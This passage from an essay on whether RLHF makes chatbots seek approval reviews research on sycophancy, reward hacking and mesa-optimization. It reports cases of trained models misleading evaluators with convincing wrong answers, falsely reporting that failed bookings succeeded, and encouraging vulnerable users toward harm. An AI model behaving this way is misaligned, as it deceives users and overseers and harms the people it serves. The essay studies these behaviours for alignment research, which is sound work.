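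After RLHF, evaluators accepted the models' outputs more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for the story questions (depending on the reward model) and by 14.3 points for programs. Correctness barely improved. To see whether the errors had become more convincing, Wen and colleagues compared acceptance on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. For the stories, acceptance rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with the other. For programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. Evaluators found the trained model's made-up evidence more persuasive and its arguments more consistent. The wrong programs were harder to read, and they could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

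The reward in the programming experiment involved no evaluators. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, a rule Wen and colleagues chose because people had tended to check programs with a couple of simple tests. Training therefore favored programs that pass simple tests, and such programs will fool anyone who relies on those tests. The model wouldn't have needed to represent a human evaluator to produce this result, even though the result sounds like a model that has learned to deceive its evaluators.

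Later work has weakened the study's main claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that much of the result may be due to major bugs. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the code cut them to 482 during training, so the model usually lacked the text it needed to find the answer. The reward model didn't receive the story either, so training could reward little besides how good an argument sounded. Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for one of the story-question experiments and found no support for the original claim, although they didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators.

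Real raters often don't have time to read long documents either, which is one defense of the original setup. But the experiments show only that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the score can't distinguish right from wrong, not how often that happens in RLHF as companies practice it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on users' reactions, which is closer to the GPT-4o case. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with users played by other language models, which also gave feedback, and the training made well-rated behavior more likely. The conversations included therapy-like talks, booking requests, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

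Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When the booking tool failed, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users rated error messages poorly and couldn't see the tool. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

Some of the simulated users, called "gameable," rated harmful validation highly, and the others didn't. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to behave badly with them and normally with everyone else. The trained model often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

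The model received different text about the two groups. The background information for gameable users implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the information for the others implied independence. A habit of responding to signs of dependence with encouragement and to signs of independence with ordinary advice would therefore be enough to explain the behavior, even if the model wasn't looking for vulnerable people to exploit. Williams and colleagues compare the behavior to a backdoor, a hidden response that only certain cues set off, though no attacker planted this one.

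The researchers also gave the trained models a private scratchpad to reason in. Some of the reasoning was consistent with strategic manipulation. More often, it consisted of strained justifications for whatever the training had rewarded, even though training hadn't included any written reasoning. These justifications don't show that the model was seeking good ratings, because they could equally come from a habit that the model explains after the fact or from a real aim that it doesn't write down.

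Both studies show that training selects outputs for their effects on people, at least where the score tracks those effects and misses the harm. To test whether the resulting policy intends those effects, one could tell the booking model that this user prefers to hear about errors, or that nobody will rate the conversation. If the model believed this and still lied about bookings, the lie would look more like a habit than an attempt to get good ratings.

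### Whose aim is approval?

RLHF has a goal in the sense that it would act differently if its actions had different effects, but that goal is narrower than approval. If the raters came to dislike flattery halfway through a training run, the weight updates would keep making the chatbot more flattering, because they respond to scores from a reward model that was finished before the raters changed their minds.

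The procedure that changes the weights aims at a score, and only the larger process, in which people supply new comparisons, keeps that score tied to approval. Williams and colleagues linked feedback and training more closely in their experiments by using new feedback on the latest version of the model in every round.

The weight updates also don't involve any model of the user. The algorithm receives a number for each answer and adjusts the weights the same way whether that number rewards a compliment or a correct sum. The reward model comes closer to representing approval, but it doesn't write the answers.

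The training process also does not plan. A person who wanted approval could think of a new compliment and predict that it would work, but training can reinforce a new way of pleasing people only after the policy has happened to produce it. Natural selection similarly depends on variation that already exists. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, better-rated behavior could emerge only through random sampling.

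A score can produce sycophancy even when it isn't based on human approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge instead of human raters. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write two grading rubrics for each, one that emphasized the value and one that emphasized its opposite. The prompt for writing the rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

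After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases on average, compared with 36.9 percent for the opposite rubrics. The difference went in the same direction for all 20 values. The effect is modest, and the researchers chose these values because they were likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the direction varied. Still, no person gave approval during training, and the increase in agreement came from how the rubric described a good answer.

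Developers choose the score and could choose a different one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest correction that keeps training from increasing agreement with false claims. The correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim. In the example with 18 − 12, the required penalty is 0.5. The two answers then earn the same reward, so agreement stays at 20 percent with the optimization procedure unchanged. In practice, inappropriate agreement is hard to detect reliably, especially when an answer only hints at it, and the paper didn't test its correction in a full training run.

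Developers mostly value approval as a means to other ends. Williams and colleagues say companies would want to train on user feedback because it costs nothing to collect, satisfied users come back, and it can help a chatbot adapt to individual tastes. Comparisons by paid raters are a practical substitute for measuring quality directly. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update when training for approval produced behavior the company didn't want.

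Training doesn't preserve this distinction between means and ends. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show why losing it can be serious. People choose things they expect to lead to good results as well as things they enjoy for their own sake. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but care about health. Common methods for learning rewards from such choices don't separate the two motives, so the learned reward can treat eating vegetables as an end in itself.

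Their main example has three states. An agent earns nothing while it waits, loses 1 point per step at an intermediate stage, and earns a large reward at the goal, after which it has to wait again. If the goal is worth 100 points and the wait lasts 100 steps on average, an agent that always continues to the goal earns about 0.97 points per step. Now suppose that a learned reward gives the intermediate stage 5 points per step, because people value getting there. Staying there then earns more than continuing to the goal, which averages only about 1 point per step under the learned reward. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

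Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists begin by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then build up to longer periods. A reward function learned from their sessions might credit each short success. Since a cured patient would stop coming, the AI could get the most reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely.

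Encouragement could go wrong in a similar way. When a student submits a bad proof, a rater might prefer a warm reply because a discouraged student is less likely to keep working. The reward model's training data records only that the rater preferred the warm reply, so the model may learn to reward warmth whether or not it leads to a better proof. Training would then push the chatbot toward praise for its own sake, even though the rater wanted the student to improve and the developer wanted a useful tutor.

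## Why might a model rewarded for approval not want approval?

Training on approval makes well-rated answers more likely, but that may not mean the resulting chatbot wants approval. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward changes what a model does but generally doesn't become something the model values. He now accepts that one of his reasons fails for language models, but his logical point doesn't depend on it.

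Turner was arguing against a view he had held throughout his PhD on reinforcement learning. A standard textbook describes the field as learning to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and many people took this to describe what the trained system tries to do.

He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Someone who finds eating pizza rewarding is a reward optimizer only if he would rather have the reward with no pizza than the pizza with no reward. Because this definition concerns only choices, the agent doesn't have to represent reward or search for ways to get it, whereas a reward-seeker, as defined earlier, has to represent its grader.

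In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. These adjust the policy directly, without using a model of the world to predict each action's consequences. They include PPO, which developers have often used for RLHF.

### What the reward does to the weights

The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. The policy writes an answer y to a prompt x, the grader gives it a reward R, and the algorithm makes this change:

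change in weights = α × R × ∇ log π(y | x).

Here α is a small step size, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. The answer and the current network determine this direction, and the reward only determines how far the weights move along it, or in the opposite direction if the reward is negative. PPO adds refinements, such as comparing each reward with a predicted reward and limiting the size of each change, but has the same basic structure.

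For the model that agrees 20 percent of the time with the user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5, suppose that agreement earns 0.5, a correction earns 0, and α is 0.1. A correction then leaves the probability of agreement unchanged because its reward is 0. For a single yes-or-no choice, the direction for agreement is 1 minus its current probability, or 0.8. One agreeing answer therefore raises the log odds of agreement by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, which increases its probability from 20 to about 20.6 percent.

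Now suppose that two things in the network affect those log odds:

log odds of agreement = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ + a constant.

The signal x₁ is 1 when the user writes "I believe". The signal x₂ is the network's prediction of the rater's taste, from 1 (wants agreement) to −1 (wants a correction). The weight w₁ is the strength of an agreement heuristic, and w₂ is how much the predicted approval influences the answer. If both signals are 1 when the model agrees, the update adds 0.04 to each weight. If the network barely predicts the rater's taste on such prompts, so that x₂ is 0.1, w₂ gains only 0.004. If it makes no such prediction, x₂ is 0 and w₂ doesn't change, however large the reward.

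Reward can do more than strengthen computations that are already running. In a real network, the same update also alters the layers that produce x₁ and x₂, so training can gradually build new computations. Turner's essay originally claimed, roughly, that reward only strengthens existing computations, but he corrected this in November 2022 because it is not true in general. He now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

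The credit is also coarse. As Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) explains, basic policy-gradient training reinforces each action in proportion to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted by a factor γ:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Developers usually score a language model's answer once, at the end, so every word in it gets the same credit. If a rater chose "you're brilliant, and 18 − 12 is 5" because of the compliment, the training update makes the wrong number more likely too.

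### Turner's argument

The equation supports only the first premise, that reward reinforces whatever produced the rewarded action. When someone eats pizza with friends, Turner says, the reward strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". It doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward. If the person had been thinking "this pizza will be so rewarding", the reward would strengthen that thought, and he could in time come to care mainly about reward, but his motives could also develop in other ways.

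Turner supposes that an agent in training thinks mostly about its task. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. The presses reinforce habits of recognizing trash, grabbing it and carrying it to the can.

On Turner's account, even if this robot later becomes intelligent enough to learn what the button does, it has no motive to press it, because training never reinforced decisions made for the sake of the button. It also has a reason not to press it, since doing so would reinforce button-pressing, and a robot that had come to care about buttons would put away less trash. Turner thinks most people avoid addictive drugs for the same reason, because they know the drugs would change what they care about.

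The theorems proving that certain reinforcement learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward don't refute this argument, because they assume that the agent tries everything often enough. An agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself, and a sensible one can avoid the experiences that would turn it into a reward optimizer.

Turner argues that training can select for agents that get reward without producing agents that want it, because selection for reward is equally strong selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for seeking red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it.

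His conclusion was more cautious than the title. He expected intelligent agents to have some weaker values about reward, as people do. He wrote that he couldn't rule out agents that value it strongly, but he denied that this is the default outcome.

A commenter who co-wrote the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* objected that its account of trained systems with their own goals already contained the basic idea. Turner answered that the paper still called reward an "objective", which he thought hid what reward does. They disagreed partly about words, since both held that a trained system's goal can differ from its reward.

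### What follows for sycophancy

A chatbot might learn the rule "agree with stated views" or the rule "predict what the rater likes and say it". Wherever raters like agreement, both rules produce the same answers and earn the same reward, so the reward alone can't favor one over the other.

Turner's argument is weaker against approval-seeking than against reward-seeking. Approval from users or raters tended to accompany the reward signal during training, but it is not the signal itself. Turner expects agents to come to value things of this kind, like the trash in the can in his example, so a chatbot that ended up caring about users' approval would fit his account well. It wouldn't be a reward optimizer, because it would choose a delighted user and no reward over a disappointed user and a high score.

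The argument therefore counts mainly against the reward-seeker. It leaves open the agreement heuristic, in-context updating and the user-approval seeker.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats training as something like Bayesian inference over "cognitive patterns", meaning computations that influence what the model does. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behavior it causes earns reward, and this reward works like evidence for the pattern. Everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely to form works like a prior. When two patterns earn the same reward, the prior determines which one training is more likely to produce.

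The same essay sorts the patterns that would earn the most reward into three broad types. A model could seek reward or something close to it, seek reward as a means to some long-term goal, or have a "kludge", a collection of narrower motives that together earn just as much reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), gives "saying sycophantic things to the user" as an example of what a kludge might contain. A model with a kludge could be as sycophantic in training as one that seeks reward, but after release it would be less likely to find a wholly new way of raising its score.

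### What might break the tie

Simplicity favors a single goal that applies everywhere. "Say what the grader will like" covers arithmetic, poetry and advice, whereas a kludge needs a separate rule for each. Redwood Research argues that seeking reward for its own sake is simpler still than seeking it as a means, because the model doesn't have to work out why reward is useful, and training might gradually remove that step if it goes unused. But the relevant simplicity is that of the whole network, and a rule that is short in English may need a lot of machinery to predict graders' tastes, unless the network already has that machinery for other purposes.

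Agreeing directly in response to "I believe" takes less computation than predicting the reader's reaction and choosing an answer to suit it, so a preference for speed favors this heuristic.

Pretraining probably gives a model some habit of agreeing and some ability to predict approval before RLHF starts. In the example with two weights, the result depends on which of these is active when the model answers an ordinary question. *The behavioral selection model* notes that pretraining still substantially influences how current models behave after reinforcement learning, though this will probably become less true as developers train harder. It also notes that models often finish training without learning some tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them.

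Variety among raters would push the model toward predicting what each rater wants. If half the raters want corrections, "I believe" is a poor guide to what will score well. On those raters' prompts, x₁ is still 1 but x₂ is −1, and the updates lower w₁ and raise w₂. Over all prompts, the changes to w₁ roughly cancel and w₂ keeps growing.

Variety among tasks can have a similar effect. A model that meets an unfamiliar kind of task has no habit suited to it, but it may be able to work out what the grader wants. If it does and scores well, training strengthens a strategy it can use on every other task.

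A toy calculation shows how strongly this can depend on the number of tasks. Let p be the probability that the model works out what the grader wants before it answers, and suppose that doing so earns 0.2 more than its untrained habits. In each update, the model answers one prompt from each of N kinds of task. On average, the update then changes the log odds of p by

α × N × p × (1 − p) × 0.2.

The factor N appears because tracking the grader is the same strategy in every task, so the tasks' contributions add up. Suppose also that the model learns a separate habit for each task, and that tracking the grader keeps its advantage of 0.2 for 500 updates, after which these habits do just as well. With α at 0.01 and p starting at 1 percent, p ends at 1.1 percent with 10 kinds of task, about 16 percent with 100, and 97 percent with 150. If p started at 0.1 percent, the same result would take about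 ten times as many kinds of task.

These numbers depend on the assumption that tracking the grader transfers perfectly between tasks and habits don't transfer at all. If habits also transferred and caught up after 50 updates, p would end at 1.1 percent with 100 kinds of task.

The habit of agreeing probably transfers well. A model that learns to agree with whatever follows "I believe" in arithmetic can use the same rule in history or medicine. In ordinary RLHF, one reward model also scores all the answers, so the tasks may differ more than the grading does. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that developers might use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case one narrow motive for each would be enough. The argument from variety therefore seems stronger for models trained on many coding and research environments, each with its own tests, than for a chatbot trained on one measure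 of users' preferences.

### Would tracking the grader win in the end?

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, objected in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He argued that gradient descent will therefore usually favor the reward-seeking policy over time.

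Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that the order of events matters. In the first examples an agent meets, completing the task and getting reward may be almost perfectly correlated, so the agent might come to want either or both. If it mainly wants to complete the task and is already intelligent enough to understand its situation, it may avoid the experiences that would teach it to want reward instead. Christiano thought this would require reward to match task completion perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

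Lukas Finnveden applied the point to human feedback. Byrnes's story is plausible if reward matches the intended task except in rare cases where the AI could seize control of the reward itself, because the agent could see those cases coming. But human raters' judgments always deviate a little from any other sensible target, so a model trained on them can almost always do slightly better by predicting which answer the human will rate highest.

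Raters have small, irregular preferences about tone, length and confidence. A crude rule of agreement would miss many of them, so a policy that predicted them would score higher. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses Turner's argument to dismiss approval-seeking. Byrnes answered that other pressures in training, such as regularization (a preference for smaller or simpler changes to the weights), can outweigh a slight advantage in reward. Neither side gave measurements. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on how long training runs and how irregular the raters' preferences are.

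### Systems that plan

The writer Gwern Branwen makes a different objection, that Turner's argument covers only a narrow class of systems. He points to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which combines a neural network that estimates how good a position is with a search through possible moves. With enough search, the program reaches the ends of games, where the actual result replaces the network's estimate. Errors in the estimates then stop affecting its moves, and it plays for the reward, which is winning. Go and chess programs of this kind will give up territory or pieces when they are ahead if that makes the win safer, since a larger margin earns no extra reward.

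Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from the learned estimates, not from searching on the reward signal directly, so the system might still be pursuing something that merely correlated with reward in the past. Gwern regards the network as a cache for the search, and argues that storing approximate results doesn't change what a calculation is for. His argument is persuasive where a system has an accurate model of its environment, has access to the true reward at the end of its search, and has time to search deeply. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to choose whatever maximizes expected reward, would optimize reward, but he doubts that we can learn much from it about systems people can build.

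A chatbot answering a question has no access to a reward at the end of its search. Best-of-N sampling comes closer because its selection step picks the candidate with the highest score, but the policy that wrote the candidates may not be aiming for that score.

Whether language models count as planners is disputed. The algorithm that trains them is usually model-free, but pretraining may well give the network a model of how people react, and a reasoning model can use it to compare several drafts. Such a network could plan for approval even though its training algorithm does not plan.

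### The argument Turner withdrew

In 2022 Turner gave a short argument for why an agent wouldn't think about reward early in training. If a robot puts away trash in a blue room, nobody expects it to start thinking "if I put this away, the wall will be blue", and Turner saw no more reason to expect it to think about reward. He argued that by the time it learned that reward exists, it would already have other values.

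Turner gave up this argument in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025). Language models already know about reward from their reading when reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward could be present from the first update. The update could then strengthen those thoughts by the same mechanism he had described for trash. He had noted in 2022 that he hadn't analyzed pretrained language models, and says he had been picturing a robot that learned everything from its trainer's button.

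The change matters even more for approval than for reward. A model can learn to think about what pleases people from novels alone, whereas to think about reward during training it must have read something about machine learning and apply it to its own situation. The withdrawn argument's claim that x₂ in the earlier example would start at 0 is therefore hard to believe for a pretrained chatbot.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, for two further reasons. Pretraining text contains the stereotype that intelligent AIs always seek reward, and a model that sees itself as an intelligent AI might imitate it. Developers can also instill priorities in language models more easily than he had expected, so they could probably make a model prioritize reward if they tried, perhaps just by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone won't produce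 a reward optimizer.

### Gaming a task and wanting the reward

Turner wrote the later essay because people kept asking whether "reward hacking" by recent models had refuted the earlier one. He says the term covers two kinds of behavior. One is specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers to a program's tests directly into the code. The other is reward optimization, in which a model tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function or searching for the input its reward model scores highest. He thinks almost all the reward hacking observed up to then was specification gaming, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude very rarely tampered with its reward.

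Flattery could be specification gaming, if a chatbot praises a bad essay out of habit, or reward optimization, if it praises the essay because it expects the reward model to score praise highly.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two things the term can mean. A model can exploit a badly specified reward in training, for example by becoming more sycophantic because the preference model scores sycophancy higher than the developers intended. This can't be established from the model alone, because it depends on what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. A model can also game a task it has been given, which can be seen without knowing how it was trained. The essay speculates that training a model to be eager to satisfy people, in conversations with nothing to game, could make it game tasks more. If that is right, a model's cheating doesn't show that it was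 rewarded for cheating in training, let alone that it wants reward.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Turner gives four readings of a model's statement "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a pattern from texts in which AIs talk about reward. It might also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. Turner's original argument was only about the last of these. "The user will like this" is at least as ambiguous, since a person who writes it may just be trying to be helpful.

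Some readers doubt that these distinctions matter much. One commenter on Turner's later essay mentioned a model that was told to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. That looks like tampering with the reward, but another reader classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, and not part of the reward itself. Someone else asked why it matters whether a model "truly" optimizes reward if it would act the same way in most situations. The reply was that developers would need to work harder to protect the reward mechanism if the model wanted the reward itself.

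The line between finding an unintended way to do a task and interfering with its grading is even harder to draw when a live human rater gives the reward, because the rater's mind is part of the mechanism that assigns it. A chatbot that misleads the rater about an answer's quality does both.

### A prediction with a threshold

Turner stated conditions under which he would count his prediction as wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible result about a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three requirements:

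1. Given a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, the system chooses the reward more than 70 percent of the time, across diverse tasks.
2. This comes from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximize reward or from training on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task is not enough.

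A second prediction concerns the cause. The result would refute that prediction too only if it held for a model that had never read about AI, if it persisted after stereotypes about badly behaved AIs were removed, or if a credible analysis showed that the training dynamics alone produced it.

The third requirement makes Turner's main prediction fairly hard to refute. A chatbot might work out what its grader likes before every answer and say that, to the user's detriment, without tampering with the grading process. It would be a reward-seeker and might pass the 70 percent test, but it would not refute the prediction unless its answers counted as deceiving the grader. A chatbot that sought the user's approval and ignored its reward would not refute it either. The prediction could therefore be true even if approval-seeking chatbots were common.

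Turner still stands by the claim that reward is not by definition a trained system's goal, and the objections don't undermine it. Training updates strengthen a prediction of approval in the same way as a reflex of agreement, and by how much depends on what the network was computing when it wrote the answer. The training algorithm also doesn't rule out a chatbot that wants approval. Since the argument from ignorance of reward no longer holds, the claim that such motives will stay secondary is a forecast that evidence about particular models could overturn.

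## What does the comparison with evolution and organisms show?

Turner observed that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. He was using an old comparison, in which natural selection corresponds to training, reproductive fitness to reward, and the organism to the policy. Selection makes traits more common if they lead to more descendants, much as training makes answers more probable if they score well. Neither fitness nor reward specifies how the organism or the policy must work internally to produce the successful behavior.

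### Two kinds of cause

Biologists distinguish a trait's ultimate cause, the history of selection that made it common, from its proximate cause, the mechanism that produces it in a living animal. The ultimate cause of people's liking for sugar is that ancestors who liked it survived shortages more often and left more children. The proximate cause is that sugar activates receptors on the tongue, which act on the brain's reward circuitry. Both explanations are true, but the ultimate one doesn't describe what a person eating a cookie is trying to do.

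The claim "ChatGPT flattered people because people like flattery" is ambiguous in the same way. It could refer to the ratings that shaped the model or to the model's own reason for choosing its words. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o supports only the first, which is the ultimate explanation.

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* also quotes their reason, which is that natural selection can't adjust an individual organism's behavior to suit a specific situation. As a test, the entry says that if taste buds maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

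Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the idea in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. A Phillips screwdriver doesn't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because its purpose is in the designer's mind, not in the screwdriver. Yudkowsky describes a taste bud, by contrast, as a sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry that makes a person want more food like what they just ate. Someone with this adaptation really does want chocolate and will plan to get it, even when it lowers their chances of having children.

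An organism that executes adaptations can therefore still have goals, though fitness usually isn't one of them. *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes evolution as first producing fixed behaviors, such as growing toward light, and later producing drives like hunger, which animals work out how to satisfy. Hunger can lead someone to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese, though no gene specifies those actions. Training on approval could have produced either an agreement heuristic, which would be like growing toward light, or a desire to please, which would be like hunger.

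### When is it right to call something an agent?

Biologists often write as if organisms, genes and even evolution had goals. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection as one. Someone who says that a cactus grows spines to keep herbivores away is treating the cactus as an agent, while someone who says that Mother Nature chose the spines is treating selection as one. According to Wilson, in a review of the book, Okasha thinks that treating organisms as agents is often justified but that treating selection as an agent often causes confusion.

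Okasha argues that three kinds of fact can justify treating an organism as an agent: its behavior is goal-directed, it responds flexibly to its environment, or it has traits that evolved because they were useful. A cactus qualifies because of its spines. But Wilson points out that the facts that justify describing organisms as agents usually aren't psychological, so it can be correct to say that a cactus protects itself even though it doesn't want anything.

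Okasha adds a condition he calls unity of purpose, meaning that the organism's traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. Some flowering plants don't meet it because their mitochondrial genes make them male-sterile, which helps those genes spread but can't be a goal of the plant. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, so it's unclear how much conflict an agent can contain.

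A chatbot's training can also serve several purposes. Developers reward helpful answers, but they train models to refuse dangerous requests even though refusals disappoint users. Such a model might seem to seek approval when it discusses a business plan, but not when it refuses to help with a weapon. One could explain both behaviors by saying that they serve the model's combined reward, but then the model would be acting as if it wanted reward rather than approval.

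Whether organisms literally have goals depends on what counts as an agent. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Okasha distinguishes organisms that are real agents from those that merely act as if they were. He says that "agency" is very often just a fancy word for the ability to respond differently in different conditions. The essay itself takes a broader view of agency, in which a hare fleeing a fox is really trying to escape. Genes may make hares cautious, but they don't determine whether a particular hare turns left or right.

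*Biological agency* (2025), by James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, rejects the idea that all organisms have agency on the grounds that current biology doesn't support it. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that we can't test whether organisms devise their own goals unless they can report on their mental states. Chatbots can produce such reports, but the reports don't help much because training also shaped what chatbots say about themselves.

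Treating selection as an agent is harder to defend. In *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, Veit (2021) agrees with Okasha that doing so probably does more harm than good, because it has often led people to think of selection as goal-directed. Veit notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin defends the practice. Okasha also finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximizes fitness.

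There is a better case for treating RLHF as an agent than for treating natural selection as one, because developers write down an objective for RLHF. But RLHF has no more foresight than natural selection does.

### An orchid and a dog

Some orchids deceive male bees or wasps into pollinating them. The flower's scent closely resembles the female's sex pheromone, and the flower often looks somewhat like her too. A male tries to mate with it and leaves with packets of pollen attached to his body, which he delivers if another flower of the same species deceives him. Many of these orchids give him no nectar.

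Selection favored this scent because orchids that attracted more male wasps left more offspring. Yet the orchid doesn't predict what a wasp will do. If the local wasps came to prefer a different scent, a plant already in flower wouldn't change its scent to match, though the species might over many generations. On Okasha's approach, a biologist can say that the orchid is trying to attract wasps, but only as a way of explaining why it has the scent.

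A chatbot's flattery could work the same way. Its compliments might influence people because training kept the kinds that had worked, even if the model has no interest in influencing anyone. The flattery would still deceive people, as the wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment deceived evaluators by passing their tests.

Dogs may be different. People have long fed, sheltered and bred the dogs they liked having around. Human favor was only part of this history. Some early dogs may have lived on scraps near human camps, and people also valued dogs for hunting and guarding. But dogs that got on well with people would often have had an advantage, and many dogs now seem to want human company.

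The evidence for such a motive is that dogs pursue contact flexibly. A dog that wants attention may stare, whine, bring a toy or put its head on someone's knee, and if one approach fails it may try another. This resembles Bennett's example of an animal that seeks food in many ways. But a dog might seek contact as a means to food, because people have fed it. The evidence would be stronger if the dog kept seeking the company of someone who had never fed it and from whom it had no reason to expect food.

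Selection favored dogs that had more puppies, but a dog that wants affection for its own sake isn't seeking it in order to have puppies. A neutered dog can't have any, but it may go on seeking affection for the rest of its life. In the comparison with chatbots, affection corresponds to a user's approval and puppies correspond to reward, so the dog is more like a model that seeks user approval than one that seeks reward.

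A dog may be a fairer comparison for a chatbot than a plant, since a plant has no brain that could hold a goal. But dogs also have pleasing traits that involve no motive. Breeders have selected for soft coats and appealing faces, and a dog doesn't grow a soft coat in order to be petted. Selection by humans may therefore have produced both a desire for company and a pleasing coat in the same animal. A chatbot could similarly praise essays out of habit while also adjusting its advice to what it expects a user to like.

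Selection favored orchids and dogs for their effects on others, but we can't tell from that alone which of them wants anything. We also can't tell whether a chatbot wants anything just from the fact that its training favored answers people liked.

### Trained systems with goals of their own

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use evolution to explain how a trained model could have a goal that differs from its training objective. They distinguish a system's purpose, which is what its designer or training process optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, but it has no goal.

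"Risks from Learned Optimization" counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained model that does this is called a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is whatever led to good performance in training, which may not be what the developers specified. As in Turner's example of the red object, an agent trained to reach red doors might later ignore a blue door and head for something else that is red. A chatbot trained on approval could likewise acquire a goal that usually accompanied approval, such as keeping the conversation pleasant.

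Most organisms, including plants, carry out heuristics that selection has favored. Human brains can also search for ways to reach a goal, so people can do things with no evolutionary precedent, such as building computers. People mostly don't care how common their genes are in the population, and some decide not to have children.

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to suggest why selection might produce fixed responses in some cases and search in others. Suppose that training can apply a total of P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of possible policies. It can use f(x) of these bits to build a model that does x bits of searching whenever it acts. The rest goes into tuning fixed responses, and has to be divided among N situations that each need a different response. The optimization applied to each situation is then

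(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With 2 situations, the best choice of x is 1, which gives 50.5 bits per situation, barely more than the 50 bits from tuning alone. With 20 situations, the best choice is 10, which gives 10 bits per situation, twice as many as tuning alone. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that plants have to rely on simple policies because evolution must spread its optimization over so many situations, whereas an animal with a nervous system can work out what to do in the situation it is in.

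"Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges that its theoretical model makes many questionable assumptions. One that is doubtful for sycophancy is that each situation needs a completely different response, since agreeing with the user may work in thousands of different conversations. But the paper also suggests that AI models that have to predict people are more likely to become optimizers. People often pursue goals, and an AI model that can reason about how they do this may be able to use the same machinery to pursue goals itself. Predicting what a rater will like could require some of this machinery.

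Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires search, which makes it narrower than Kenton and colleagues' standard. But Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent but unsafe objectives that worry them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

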